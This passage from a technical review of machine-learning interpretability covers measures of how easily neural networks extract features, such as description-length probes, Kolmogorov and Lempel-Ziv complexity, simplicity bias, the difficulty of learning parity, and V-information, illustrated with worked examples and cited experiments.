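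For each pair, they found the smallest share of shortcut-only sentences in the training data at which the model's F-score, which combines missed cases and false alarms, exceeded 0.99 on the test set. A third of the test sentences had only the shortcut, so a model that relied on it could not reach that score. They then measured Spearman's rank correlation between this threshold and relative extractability, which is −1 when one ranking exactly reverses the other. It was −0.82 for BERT, −0.74 for RoBERTa, −0.67 for T5, −0.58 for the GloVe network and −0.50 for GPT-2. Models tended to need fewer shortcut-only sentences to adopt the core feature when it was easier to extract relative to the shortcut. When the core feature was the easier of the two, the models adopted it even with no shortcut-only sentences in training.

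This is better evidence than the match between decodability before and after training, because the outcome is behaviour on sentences where the features disagree. Several details limit it:

- The 20 pairs drew their core features from only three grammatical constructions, so they are not 20 independent tests.
- The core feature's code length alone predicted little, with correlations between −0.08 and 0.48. Within each model, the shortcuts' code lengths varied at least 15-fold and the core features' less than tenfold. The experiment therefore tests mainly whether easier shortcuts are harder to dislodge.
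- Sentences with only the core feature were hard to generate. Lovering and colleagues instead estimated its code length by training a classifier to separate shortcut-only sentences from those with both features. A model has to learn the same distinction to stop relying on the shortcut, so the predictor and the outcome overlap. The weak correlations for the core feature alone suggest that this overlap explains little of the result.
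- When computing code lengths, they updated all the weights of the model. Their score thus measures how readily a pretrained model learns a feature in isolation, and does not directly validate description lengths from probes on frozen activations.

Some of the codes in the preliminary experiment were also longer than a uniform code, which makes no predictions. A uniform code for 200,000 binary labels takes 200 kilobits, but the codes for two of the core features took 242 and 398 kilobits. Classifiers trained on the small early blocks had overfitted and gave many correct labels a very low probability. The order of the features may still be right, but the number of bits is no longer the minimum needed to encode the labels.

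Lovering and colleagues do not claim that extractability causes a model to use a feature. To test whether it does, they suggest training a model on an intermediate task that makes the feature more extractable, then checking whether the model's use of the feature changes.

### Converting bits into training examples

Marty and colleagues propose a formula for the exchange between ease and evidence. For N training examples, the total cost of a rule is the length L of the rule plus N times D, the extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. They estimate the lengths with online coding. The core rule becomes cheaper overall when N exceeds

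N* = (L_core − L_shortcut) / (D_shortcut − D_core)

In the worked example, the parts of the code left for the rules were 290 and 120 bits, a difference of 170. Suppose that the 290 bits describe a perfect core rule and the 120 bits describe a shortcut that is wrong on a random 10% of examples. The shortcut then requires an extra 0.47 bits per label, so the core rule gives the shorter total code after about 360 examples. If the shortcut is wrong on only 1%, it requires an extra 0.08 bits per label, and the core rule's total code becomes shorter after about 2,100 examples.

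The formula agrees with the direction of Lovering and colleagues' result that a network needs less evidence against the shortcut to use the core feature when that feature is more extractable. But it assumes that a network selects rules as an ideal compressor would, which is a hypothesis about training that doesn't follow from the definition of description length.

### Sample size can reverse the ranking

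Description length depends on how many labels the experimenter sends, so the choice of sample size can change which of two features counts as more extractable. Suppose that feature P takes 1 bit per label for the first 100 labels and 0.1 bits per label after that, because the activations carry it imperfectly. Feature Q takes 1 bit per label for the first 400 labels and none after that. With 1,000 labels, P takes 190 bits and Q takes 400. With 10,000 labels, P takes 1,090 bits and Q still takes 400. The ranking reverses because the probe needs fewer labels to learn P roughly, but only learns Q perfectly.

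Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020) found such reversals on real data in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*. They compared representations for the same labels, whereas an availability study compares features in the same representation, but the calculation is the same. For handwritten digits, a representation from an autoencoder (a network trained to reconstruct its input) gave the shortest code with 60 labelled images. With about 32,000 images, a network pretrained on photographs gave a code less than half as long. For parts of speech, ELMo's lowest layer gave the shortest code of the three layers with 461 examples and the longest with about 475,000.

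Their remedy is surplus description length (SDL). The experimenter first chooses a tolerance ε, the loss at which a probe counts as having learned the feature. If L(n) is the expected loss of a probe trained on n examples, then

SDL = Σₙ max(0, L(n) − ε)

The sum runs over an unlimited supply of examples, but stops growing once the loss stays below the tolerance ε. With a tolerance of 0.1 bits, feature P has a surplus of 90 bits and Q has 360. With a tolerance of 0.05 bits, Q has 380 and P's surplus is infinite, because its probe never reaches the tolerance. The ranking therefore depends on an explicit standard of success that the experimenter chooses, rather than on how large the dataset happens to be. If the data run out before a probe reaches the tolerance, the experimenter can report only a lower bound on the surplus. This happened with the autoencoder's representation of digits even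 at 32,000 images.

A natural way to judge a feature's availability is to compare the number of examples a probe needs to learn it with the size of the network's own training set. A feature that a probe learns only after a million examples is of little use to a network that trains on 5,000.

### The choice of probe

Whitney and colleagues acknowledge that SDL, like the other measures, depends on the probe and how it learns. Voita and Titov's ten settings cover only part of this dependence, because all ten probes had one or two hidden layers and differed mainly in width. The four-point example, with inputs (2a, b), shows how much a larger change can matter. The table gives online code lengths for 1,000 labels in the same four blocks as before, with the four inputs equally common in each block. The probe is a logistic regression on the raw input that starts from zero weights and takes very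 small steps. Training time is the step size multiplied by the number of steps.

| Training time per probe | a | b | ab |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 411 bits | 744 bits | 1,000 bits |
| 10 | 134 bits | 239 bits | 1,000 bits |
| Unlimited | about 100 bits | about 100 bits | 1,000 bits |

With limited training, description length reflects the stronger signal of a, but a linear probe's final accuracy does not. With unlimited training the difference disappears, because the probe fits both features perfectly after the first block. The product ab takes 1,000 bits in every row only because the probe is linear, and a probe with a suitable hidden layer would need fewer.

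Immer and colleagues (2021), in *Probing as Quantifying Inductive Bias*, replace the single probe with a family of probes. For each probe, they compute the Bayesian evidence, which is the probability of all the observed labels, averaged over weights drawn from the probe's prior. A flexible probe does not automatically have the highest evidence, because most of its possible weights fit the labels badly. A representation's score for a task is the highest evidence of any probe in the family. In their experiments, different representations did best with different architectures and settings, so they warn that using a single configuration might mislead.

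This approach is closely related to description length. The negative logarithm of the evidence is a code length, and the variational code is an upper bound on it, so Immer and colleagues' score corresponds to the shortest code over a family of probes. The score removes one arbitrary choice, but the experimenter still has to choose the family and the priors. It is also harder to use as a measure of availability, because a network cannot select the best probe for each feature and has to extract all the features with its own layers and optimizer. A probe that resembles those layers may predict the network's reliance on a feature better than the probe with the highest evidence.

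### Repeated items in the probing data

One argument for description length was that accuracy hardly separates trained networks from random ones. When Voita and Titov randomised ELMo's layers above the word embeddings, the best probe accuracy at tagging parts of speech fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, while the online code length grew from 192 to 294 kilobits.

In *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023) attribute much of the similarity in accuracy between trained and random networks to the data. They found that most of the 17 datasets they examined repeat many training items in the test set. In three part-of-speech datasets, a rule that recalls the label from training could classify between 90% and 98% of the test items. When they removed such items from one of these datasets, a linear probe scored 80% on BERT and 26% on a randomly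 initialized BERT. Their figures imply scores of about 94% and 63% before the removal, so memorisation accounted for more than half of the random network's accuracy. They conclude that an ordinary probe can separate trained from random networks once the data are clean, and that description length may be unnecessary for this purpose.

The evidence is mixed across tasks. The random networks lost more accuracy than the pretrained ones in 11 of the 17 datasets. On one test of grammatical dependencies, a linear probe still scored 64% on BERT and 63% on its random counterpart after filtering. The baselines also differ. Voita and Titov kept ELMo's trained word embeddings, which leaves more genuine information for a probe to find, while Ray Choudhury and Kalra randomised the whole network.

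Ray Choudhury and Kalra also doubt, on theoretical grounds, that the number of bits needed to describe the probe provides any information about the activations. For a simple probe with p weights and a large number n of examples, a classical approximation puts this number at (p/2) log₂ n, whatever the activations contain. But the approximation fails when there are few examples relative to the number of weights. A two-class linear probe on BERT's 768 activations has 769 weights, and the formula gives about 3,800 bits for 1,000 examples, nearly four times the length of the uniform code. Most of the difference in description length between easy and hard features arises in those early examples. The number of bits needed to encode the labels using the probe also depends on the activations, whatever the size of the dataset. Ray Choudhury and Kalra say that their paper is not a general criticism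 of description-length probes.

For a study of availability, this finding matters mainly because repeated items can make a feature appear more extractable than it is. If the same word or image appears in several blocks and the feature depends on the item's identity, a probe can shorten the code by memorising the item. Experimenters can avoid this by removing repeated items before they compute the code.

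### Excess description length measures what training adds

Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, apply the online code to a whole model during fine-tuning. They want to distinguish fine-tuning that elicits an ability the model already had from fine-tuning that teaches a new one. They add up the loss on each training example just before the model learns from it, then subtract what the same number of new examples would cost under the final model:

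EDL = Σᵢ ℓ(θᵢ₋₁; xᵢ, yᵢ) − n · L_test(θ*)

Here ℓ is the loss on one example, θᵢ₋₁ are the weights before training on example i, and L_test(θ*) is the final model's average loss on new examples. If the final loss in the worked example is 0.05 bits per new example, the excess description length (EDL) is 170 − 50 = 120 bits for the easy feature and 340 − 50 = 290 bits for the hard one. The original form of SDL instead subtracts the best achievable loss, which is usually unknown. EDL can be computed from just the training record and a test set, and it is never larger than the original SDL.

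Donoway and colleagues expect the excess per example to fall steadily with more data when fine-tuning elicits an ability the model already has, and to rise at first when it teaches a new one. They report that teaching a model a related skill beforehand can replace the initial rise with a steady fall and reduce the information needed by a factor of roughly 10 to 100. A feature may therefore also become more available when earlier training has already supplied its components.

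However, EDL measures how much better a model has become at predicting the labels, whichever feature it uses, so it differs from availability. A model that learned the background in Waterbirds and one that learned the bird could have the same EDL. EDL also depends on the final model, so an experimenter can compute it on data with competing features only after the competition is over.

Training a model separately on each feature would avoid both problems, but a low EDL would still be ambiguous. If a model cannot learn a binary feature at all, encoding 1,000 labels takes 1,000 bits during training, and encoding another 1,000 afterwards takes the same number, so the EDL is zero. If the model can already read the feature at 0.05 bits per label, each set of labels takes 50 bits and the EDL is again zero. The original description length separates these cases, because it is 1,000 bits in the first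 and 50 in the second. EDL can rank features by availability only when the final losses are equal.

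## Is a simple feature one with a short program?

The description length of a feature depends on the probe that an experimenter trains. A more general proposal does without a network and measures the length of the shortest program that computes the feature. This is its Kolmogorov complexity. For a string x and a programming language U that can express any computation, it is

K_U(x) = min { length of q : running the program q in U prints x }

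*Symmetry and simplicity spontaneously emerge from the algorithmic nature of evolution* gives the example of a 1,000-digit string that repeats "01". A command to print "01" 500 times takes only 21 characters. Most strings have no such short description, because there aren't enough short programs. Fewer than one in a thousand strings of n bits have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string.

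No procedure can compute the length of every string's shortest program. To confirm that a program is the shortest, a search would have to rule out every shorter one, but some of those run forever, and no general test can identify which ones.

The length also depends on the language, though only up to a constant. A program written in one language will run in another if an interpreter precedes it, and the interpreter has the same length for every string. The constant is negligible for very long strings, but when the programs for two features differ by a few bits, the choice of language can change which feature counts as simpler. Mingard, Rees and colleagues note in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023) that a suitable choice of machine can make any given string arbitrarily simple.

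### Compressing a truth table

Researchers approximate Kolmogorov complexity by compressing the feature's truth table. For a feature of n input bits, the table lists its values for all 2ⁿ inputs in numerical order. For example, the table for the XOR of two bits is 0110, which gives its values for the inputs 00, 01, 10 and 11.

The usual compressor is based on an algorithm that Abraham Lempel and Jacob Ziv published in 1976. It reads the string from left to right and cuts it into words, ending each word as soon as it differs from everything earlier in the string. The XOR of the last two bits of a four-bit input has the table 0110011001100110, which the algorithm cuts into four words:

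0 | 1 | 10 | 011001100110

The third word is 10 because 1 has already occurred but 10 has not. From the fifth digit on, the string only repeats itself, so the rest is a single word. An irregular table of the same length, 0100110001111010, needs eight words:

0 | 1 | 00 | 11 | 000 | 111 | 101 | 0

Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, turn the count into a complexity score. For a table of N entries, they average the number of words over a forward and a backward reading:

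K_LZ = log₂ N × (words forward + words backward) / 2

A table containing only zeros or only ones gets the minimum score, log₂ N. The XOR table has four words in each direction, so it scores 4 × 4 = 16. The irregular table has eight words forward and seven backward, so it scores 4 × 7.5 = 30. This is more than the table's length of 16 bits, so the scores of short tables are useful only for comparing tables of equal length.

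The approximation can miss a regularity. The digits of π have a short program, but a Lempel-Ziv compressor finds almost no repetition in them. The score also depends on the order of the inputs, which is not a property of the feature. Valle Pérez and colleagues report that this effect is negligible for simple orderings.

### Random weights favour simple functions

The argument that networks prefer features with short programs starts from random choice. If a monkey types on a keyboard with M keys, the probability of typing a particular text of 1,000 characters is 1/M¹⁰⁰⁰. If a computer instead runs what the monkey types, the string that repeats "01" has a probability of at least 1/M²¹, because 21 correct characters are enough. Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, derived a similar result for systems much simpler than a computer.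 If a system turns randomly chosen inputs into outputs, the probability of an output x satisfies approximately

P(x) ≤ 2^(−a·K(x) + b)

Here K is a computable approximation such as the Lempel-Ziv score, and a and b depend on the system but not on x. The result requires a nonlinear system that has a short description and maps many inputs to the same output. It implies that if a system favours some outputs, those outputs must be simple, but it does not prove that the system favours any.

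Valle Pérez and colleagues applied this to neural networks by treating the weights as the input and the function the network computes as the output. Their network had seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 ReLU units and one binary output. It could express nearly all of the 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) possible functions. They drew random weights up to 10¹⁰ times and counted how often each function appeared. Some functions appeared again and again, although even one repeat would be extremely unlikely if all functions were equally probable. The frequencies fitted a curve on which the most common function has a probability of about 1%. Every function with a high probability had a low Lempel-Ziv score.

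There are far more complex functions than simple ones, so complex functions could still be more probable in total. The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ. If each has a probability of about 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel, and a random network is about equally likely to compute a function of any level of complexity. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) found an almost flat distribution of this kind in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, the published version of the 2023 preprint.

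They then tested whether weakening the bias towards simple functions changes what trained networks learn. With a different activation function, tanh, the bias weakens as the random starting weights become more spread out. They trained ten-layer tanh networks on 64 of the 128 possible inputs and tested them on the other 64. With a narrow spread, the most common solution was usually simpler than the true function. With a spread eight times as wide, the solutions were typically more complex than the true function, and the networks made many more errors when the true function was simple. The simplest functions were still about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function with the wider spread, but this was not enough to offset the much larger number of complex functions.

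This experiment is better evidence than a correlation because it tested the effect of changing the bias. But the spread of the starting weights can also affect how gradient training proceeds, so the bias may not account for the whole difference.

To apply the argument to availability, suppose that a shortcut and a core feature both fit the training data perfectly, and that training selects among the functions that fit in proportion to their probability under random weights. If both probabilities are at the upper bound, the odds in favour of the shortcut are 2^(a(K_core − K_shortcut)). With a = 1 and a core feature whose program is ten bits longer, training would select the shortcut about 1,000 times as often. The assumption about how training selects functions is the weaker one. Valle Pérez and colleagues call their version of it informal, and Mingard and colleagues cite comparisons on several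 datasets in which it held approximately.

Even if training does select functions this way, the formula gives only a maximum probability. This means that high-probability functions must be simple, but a function can be simple and still have a very low probability. The 2023 preprint gives an example with five binary inputs. The table that repeats 0011 eight times is the fourth input bit. The table that repeats 1001 eight times is 1 when the last two bits are equal (the negation of their XOR). Both tables have four words in each direction and score 20, but Mingard and colleagues never observed the second function in 100 million random draws.

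Such exceptions are common. *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* reports that many outputs have probabilities far below the bound. *Generic predictions of output probability based on complexities of inputs and outputs* shows that these outputs come from unusually simple inputs. Simple inputs are rare, so all the exceptions together have little probability. They therefore matter little for explaining why networks usually generalise, but a great deal for measuring availability, which requires ranking the particular features in a dataset.

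### Which image cue do networks choose?

The most direct test on images is in *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?* (Scimeca, Oh and colleagues, 2021), which added colours to DSprites, a dataset of simple shapes on a black background. In the training images, colour, scale, shape and orientation each had three categories that always matched the label, so every cue had a predictivity of 1. In the test images, the cues varied independently. A network that labels test images entirely by colour scores 100% when colour defines the correct answer and 33.3% when any other cue does.

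Scimeca and colleagues trained three kinds of network ten times each: a fully connected network, a 20-layer ResNet and a vision transformer, which divides an image into patches and compares them. All three relied overwhelmingly on colour. The fully connected network and the transformer ignored the other cues almost completely, while the ResNet also made some use of scale, shape and orientation, in that order. When colour was removed as a cue, the networks relied on scale instead, and the order of the remaining cues did not change.

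They defined a cue's complexity as the complexity of the simplest model whose error on the cue's labels is below a small threshold. To estimate it, they searched only 20-layer ResNets of different widths, used the number of parameters as a stand-in for program length, and set the threshold at 1% of the training images misclassified.

| Cue | Parameters needed | Order in which the ResNet relied on it |
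| --- | --- | --- |
| Colour | 1,200 | 1 |
| Scale | 4,600 | 2 |
| Shape | 17,600 | 3 |
| Orientation | more than 273,000 | 4 |

The two orders match exactly, although even the largest network tested did not reach the threshold for the orientation cue. The comparison avoids the circularity problem because the parameter counts come from networks trained on one cue at a time, and the reliance scores come from networks trained on all four. But four cues can be ordered in only 24 ways, so an unrelated score would match the full order about 4% of the time. The cues also differ in ways other than complexity. For example, colour fills the whole object, so its signal covers more pixels than the outline that distinguishes shapes.

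Scimeca and colleagues also tested the parameter-space explanation, that more settings of the weights implement simple cues. They first trained a network to use one cue, then shifted its weights by a random amount and retrained it on images in which all cues matched the label. The farther they could shift the weights before the network abandoned its original cue, the larger they took that cue's region of weight space to be. Colour had the largest region, followed by shape, scale and orientation. The order of reliance was the same except that scale came before shape, so the explanation fits the most and least used cues better than the two between them. The distance the weights can shift is also only a rough guide to the volume of a region with hundreds of thousands of dimensions.

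On a second dataset, of faces, the networks relied most on ethnicity, then gender, then age. The networks were perfectly accurate on images where all three cues matched the label, but none of these cues accounted for that accuracy, which suggests that the networks also used an unlabelled cue. Scimeca and colleagues give complexity estimates only for the four cues in DSprites.

### Linear pieces, frequency and sensitivity

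Other measures of simplicity describe the shape of a function instead of its program. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* defines a feature's complexity as the smallest number of straight pieces in a decision boundary that classifies as accurately as the feature allows. In one of the paper's two-dimensional datasets, a single straight line separates the classes along one axis, while the other axis requires four pieces. The trained networks learned the straight line, even though a boundary that used both features would leave a wider margin between the classes and so tolerate larger disturbances to the input.

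However, networks do not always rely on a linearly separable feature over one that requires a nonlinear boundary. *A neural anisotropic view of underspecification in deep learning* (2021) constructs a dataset with one feature of each kind. The networks relied only on the linear feature when it lay along one of the few input directions that their architecture separates most easily. For other directions, the number of straight pieces in each feature's boundary did not predict the networks' behaviour. Two features that each need one straight piece can therefore differ in availability because they point in different directions.

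Frequency measures how rapidly the label changes as the input moves. If a label alternates between two classes m times along a line, its frequency is proportional to m. According to Paren, work from 2023 proposed that low-frequency features are simple and that networks therefore learn them first. Mingard and colleagues cite studies of frequency as one of several lines of evidence that networks fit simple patterns before complex ones. However, a high-frequency feature can still have a short program. A program for the alternating label only has to store m, which takes about one bit for m = 2 and about ten bits for m = 1,000, although the frequency is 500 times higher.

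For binary inputs, the corresponding measure is average sensitivity, the share of single-bit flips that change the output:

S(f) = (1 / (n·2ⁿ)) × Σₓ Σᵢ |f(x) − f(x with bit i flipped)|

A feature that copies one of n bits has a sensitivity of 1/n, because only flipping that bit changes the feature. A random function has a sensitivity of about one half. The parity of all n bits has the maximum sensitivity, 1, because flipping any bit changes it. Mingard and colleagues describe earlier work in which networks with random weights were, on average, much less sensitive than functions drawn at random.

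Valle Pérez and colleagues compared several measures of complexity. One is the size of the smallest logical expression for the function, and another is the sum of its average sensitivity and the share of two-bit flips that change its output. All the measures correlate, though they differ in which regularities they capture. This supports Paren's view that the choice of measure matters little. But the functions came from networks with random weights, so the comparison mostly leaves out functions that have a short program but that networks rarely produce. The measures are most likely to disagree on those functions.

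Four functions of four bits illustrate the disagreement. The last column gives the number of inputs on which the best single bit, or its negation, matches the function.

| Function | Truth table | Lempel-Ziv score | Sensitivity | Best single bit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Third bit | 0011001100110011 | 16 | 0.25 | 16 of 16 |
| Parity of the last two bits | 0110011001100110 | 16 | 0.5 | 8 of 16 |
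| Parity of all four bits | 0110100110010110 | 28 | 1 | 8 of 16 |
| Irregular function | 0100110001111010 | 30 | 0.5 | 10 of 16 |

The Lempel-Ziv score does not separate the third bit from a two-bit parity, although a linear classifier can compute the third bit but not the parity. Sensitivity separates them, but it gives the two-bit parity the same value as the irregular function. In the four-point example, with inputs (2a, b), the truth tables of a, b and ab all have a Lempel-Ziv score of 6. The number of linear pieces (one, one and two) and the sensitivity (0.5, 0.5 and 1) both rank ab as the most complex. None of the three measures ranks a above b, because none depends on the factor of 2.

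### Why parity is hard for gradient training

Parity has a short program but is hard for neural networks to learn. To compute a k-parity, a program has to store which k input bits count and then check whether an odd number of them are 1. There are about 566 million ways to choose 15 of 32 input bits, so specifying one choice takes about 29 bits. The full truth table has more than four billion entries.

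The truth table also compresses well once there are enough inputs. The parity of all n bits takes 2n − 1 Lempel-Ziv words for every n from 2 to 7, so each additional input adds two words while doubling the length of the table. With seven inputs the score is 91, whereas a table of 128 entries without any pattern would score roughly 128 or more. If the word count keeps growing at this rate, the score with 20 inputs will be 780, for a table of over a million entries. With only four inputs, however, the compressor hardly distinguishes parity from the irregular function, as the table above shows. The approximation fails here, since parity has a short program for any number of inputs.

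Parity can be fairly compared with the majority function, which is 1 when more than half of the chosen bits are 1. The two programs store the same list of bits and differ only in the final step, so their Kolmogorov complexities are almost equal. But they provide very different evidence about which bits matter. If the label is the majority of 15 bits, each of those bits alone gives the correct label on 60% of inputs, so a network can improve a little by using any one of them. Each bit alone gives the correct parity on exactly 50% of inputs, because flipping any other chosen bit reverses the parity, which splits the inputs with a given value of that bit evenly between the two labels. Even 14 of the 15 bits together do no better than 50%, so a network gains no accuracy on parity unless it uses all 15.

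This absence of partial progress also limits the gradient. Let f be the network's output and y the label, coded as ±1, and let g be the rate at which f changes with one of the weights. For squared error, (f − y)²/2, the gradient for that weight is the average of

f·g − y·g

Only the second term depends on the label, so the network can learn about the right bits only from the average of y·g. If y is a parity, this average is the correlation between g and that parity. Any two different parities agree on exactly half of the inputs, so they are uncorrelated. The squares of g's correlations with all possible parities therefore add up to at most the average of g². With 566 million candidates, the squared correlation with the correct parity is on average at most 1/566,000,000 of the average of g². The useful part of the gradient is then typically about 1/24,000 of the size of g.

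A training set of m examples adds a random error of about 1/√m times the size of g, which hides the useful part unless the network has hundreds of millions of examples. For the majority function, the correlation between a chosen bit and the label is 0.21, well above the random error of about 0.03 with 1,000 examples.

The calculation also shows how steeply the difficulty rises with k:

| Chosen bits out of 32 | Possible choices | Bits needed to store the choice |
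| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 32 | 5 |
| 2 | 496 | 9 |
| 4 | 35,960 | 15 |
| 15 | 566 million | 29 |

Networks can therefore learn parities of a few bits. Lampinen and colleagues' networks, for example, learned a parity of four bits out of 32. Paren's review of the literature reports that standard networks learn a parity of k bits out of n in a number of steps that grows roughly as n raised to a multiple of k. For most of that time the training loss barely changes, although the weights are slowly moving towards the solution. Fully connected networks and transformers also differ in how large a parity they can learn.

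Large parities are hard to learn by gradient training but not by every method. If the labels have no noise, each example gives one linear equation, modulo 2, in 32 unknowns, one for whether each input bit counts. Any 32 examples with independent equations are enough to solve for all of them. An ideal compressor would also need few examples. Suppose a parity of 15 bits always gives the correct label, while a shortcut that uses a single bit is wrong on 10% of examples. Storing which input bits are used takes 29 bits for the parity and 5 for the shortcut. If we count only these bits as the description of each rule, Marty and colleagues' formula gives a shorter total code for the parity after about 50 examples. A network trained by gradient descent on 50 examples has almost no chance of finding the parity.

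Mingard and colleagues report that networks trained on some of the possible inputs can even do worse than chance on parity when tested on the others. A likely reason is that networks tend to have low sensitivity, which means they give similar inputs the same label. With the parity of all the bits, flipping any single bit changes the label.

The difficulty of learning a parity also depends on the distribution of the inputs, which Kolmogorov complexity leaves out. Paren cites a proof that gradient training can learn parities when the input bits are not evenly distributed. Suppose the bits are coded as ±1 and each is +1 on 75% of examples. The label of a four-bit parity then has a covariance of 0.09 with each of its four bits and zero with every other bit. The gradient therefore differs between the bits that matter and the rest, even though the program and truth table are the same as for evenly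 distributed bits.

Program length measures how much information it takes to specify a feature, but availability also depends on whether training can find that information step by step. A short program is therefore weak evidence that a feature is available. Scimeca and colleagues' parameter counts are less vulnerable to this problem than a Lempel-Ziv score, because each network had to learn the cue by gradient training. A network with a few hidden units can represent a large parity but would be unlikely to learn it to 1% error, so the parity would receive a high count despite its short program. The training requirement may be one reason the counts matched the order in which networks relied on the cues. If so, the match is better evidence that networks tend to rely on cues that small networks can learn than that they tend to rely on cues with short programs.

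## How many layers and how much training does a feature need?

Some measures of availability, unlike program length, are defined relative to a network. One is the number of layers a trained network needs before a simple classifier can read the feature. Another is the number of training steps a network needs to learn the feature.

### V-information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined V-information to measure what an observer with limited computing power can learn from data. The experimenter first chooses a predictive family V, which is the set of predictors the observer may use. Each predictor f turns an input x into a probability distribution over the values of a feature z, and can also make a prediction with no input, written ∅. The V-entropy is the lowest average loss that any predictor in the family can reach or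 approach:

H_V(z) = inf_{f in V} E[ −log f[∅](z) ]

H_V(z | x) = inf_{f in V} E[ −log f[x](z) ]

V-information is the reduction in loss that the input makes possible:

I_V(x → z) = H_V(z) − H_V(z | x)

Every family V must let the observer ignore the input, so V-information is never negative. If V contains all possible predictors, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information.

The choice of predictor family determines which features count as usable. In the four-point example, with inputs (2a, b), a family of logistic regressions gives 1 bit of V-information about a, 1 bit about b and none about ab. A family of networks with one hidden layer gives 1 bit about each of the three. Processing an input can never increase its mutual information with a feature, but it can increase the V-information. For example, a hidden layer that computes ab makes that feature usable to a linear predictor.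 Unlike description length, V-information depends only on the best predictor's loss, not on how many examples are needed to find that predictor.

### A complexity score from the layers of a network

Thomas Fel, Louis Béthune and colleagues turned V-information into a measure of complexity in *Understanding Visual Feature Reliance through the Lens of Complexity*. They ask how early in a trained network a linear probe can read a feature. For a network with n layers, where f_ℓ(x) stands for the activations at layer ℓ, the score is

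K(z, x) = 1 − (1/n) Σ_ℓ I_V( f_ℓ(x) → z )

Their predictive family consists of linear probes that predict a bell curve with a fixed variance of one half. For such a curve, the loss is the squared error plus a constant. The V-entropy is therefore the variance of z plus that constant, and the conditional V-entropy is the variance left over after a linear regression, plus the same constant. The difference is

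I_V( f_ℓ(x) → z ) = Var(z) · R²

where R² is the share of the feature's variance that the regression explains. For a feature scaled to a variance of 1, K is one minus the average R² over the layers. A score near 0 means that a linear probe can read the feature throughout the network, and a score near 1 means that it can hardly read it anywhere. (One sentence in the paper gives the opposite direction, but the formula and the appendix agree that a high score means a complex feature.)

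The table gives invented values for two features in a network with four layers.

| Layer | R² for blue sky | R² for whiskers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 0.9 | 0.35 |
| K | 0.1 | 0.65 |

K distinguishes the two features, but a probe on the last layer would not. However, a third feature with an R² of 0.35 at every layer would also score 0.65, even though extra layers don't make it easier to decode. A high score can therefore mean that a feature emerges late or that no layer represents it well.

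The score also assumes that each layer makes features as easy as possible for a linear probe to decode. A network might instead encode a feature nonlinearly for a few layers to make a later step easier. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that K would then overestimate the feature's complexity.

### Ten thousand features of an ImageNet network

Fel and colleagues applied the score to a ResNet-50 that they trained on ImageNet for 90 epochs, or passes through the data. The network reached 78.9% accuracy on the validation images. Because a single unit often responds to several unrelated things, they extracted features with non-negative matrix factorization, which expresses the activations in the penultimate layer as sums of fixed patterns with no negative weights. Each pattern is a feature, and its weight in an image is the feature's value. They fitted ten patterns for each of the 1,000 classes,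 which gave 10,000 features from a layer of 2,048 units. Activations rebuilt from these patterns led to the same predictions as the original activations over 99% of the time.

They computed K for each feature on 20,000 validation images, sorted the features into 150 clusters and inspected 30 of them across the range of values of K. The simple features included the colours of sky, sea and grass, as well as lines, blurred backgrounds and watermarks. Features of medium complexity responded to low-resolution images, trademarks and people, although ImageNet has no class for people in general. The complex features included ears, curves, insect legs and whiskers.

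To find out when each feature appeared, the team used a linear probe to predict its final values from the penultimate layer at earlier epochs. They averaged the V-information over epochs in the same way that K averages it over layers. The two scores had a correlation of nearly 0.5, so features that need more layers also tend to need more training. But either score accounts for only about a quarter of the variation in the other, so the number of layers a feature needs is a poor substitute for measuring how long a network takes to learn it.

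They also traced where the features flow. Each block of a ResNet adds the output of its own layers, g, to a copy of its input:

f_{ℓ+1}(x) = f_ℓ(x) + g_ℓ( f_ℓ(x) )

For the 100 simplest features, after the third block, the copied input carried nearly all the information about the final feature. The network computed these features early and passed them on with little change. For the 100 most complex features, information built up gradually in both the copy and the new output. Part of this contrast follows from the definition of K, because a feature can have a low K only if early layers represent it.

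### Simple features and important features

The last layer of the network is linear, so the score y for a class is a sum of feature values multiplied by weights. Fel and colleagues define a feature's importance as the average size of its term in that sum:

importance = E[ |z · ∂y/∂z| ]

The important features were mostly simple by the end of training, but not after the first epoch. The average complexity of the features rose quickly at first and then levelled off. The most important 1% became simpler as training continued, which means the network came to compute them in earlier layers. Some features may therefore be simple because the network relied on them, rather than the other way round.

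Frequency and predictivity could also produce this correlation. As Fel and colleagues point out, a feature that appears in many images has a higher average importance than a rare one with the same weight. Predictivity was not controlled either, so some simple features may have been important because they were more predictive.

The 10,000 features probably also include too few complex ones. The factorization minimizes the error in reproducing the activations, which favours features that account for a large share of the variance. Lampinen and colleagues found that hard features can account for a very small share even when a network computes them perfectly. The complex features that the factorization did find matter more as a group than their individual scores suggest, since removing the most complex ones step by step noticeably reduced the network's performance.

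### Prediction depth

Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021), in *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, measure the layers that a network needs for a single example. They call this the prediction depth and compute it as follows:

1. Record the activations of the training images at several layers, including the raw input and the output probabilities.
2. At each layer, classify the example by a majority vote of its 30 nearest training images.
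3. Find the earliest layer from which every vote agrees with the network's final output.

Suppose the votes for an image, from the input (layer 0) to layer 5, are plane, bird, plane, bird, bird, bird, and the network's output is "bird". The prediction depth is 3, because the votes match the output from layer 3 onward. Prediction depth doesn't depend on the true label, so a confidently misclassified image can have a low depth.

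Prediction depths correlated between networks trained from different random seeds and between different architectures. The correlation was stronger between two convolutional networks than between a convolutional network and a fully connected one. The networks also tended to learn images with low prediction depth earlier in training.

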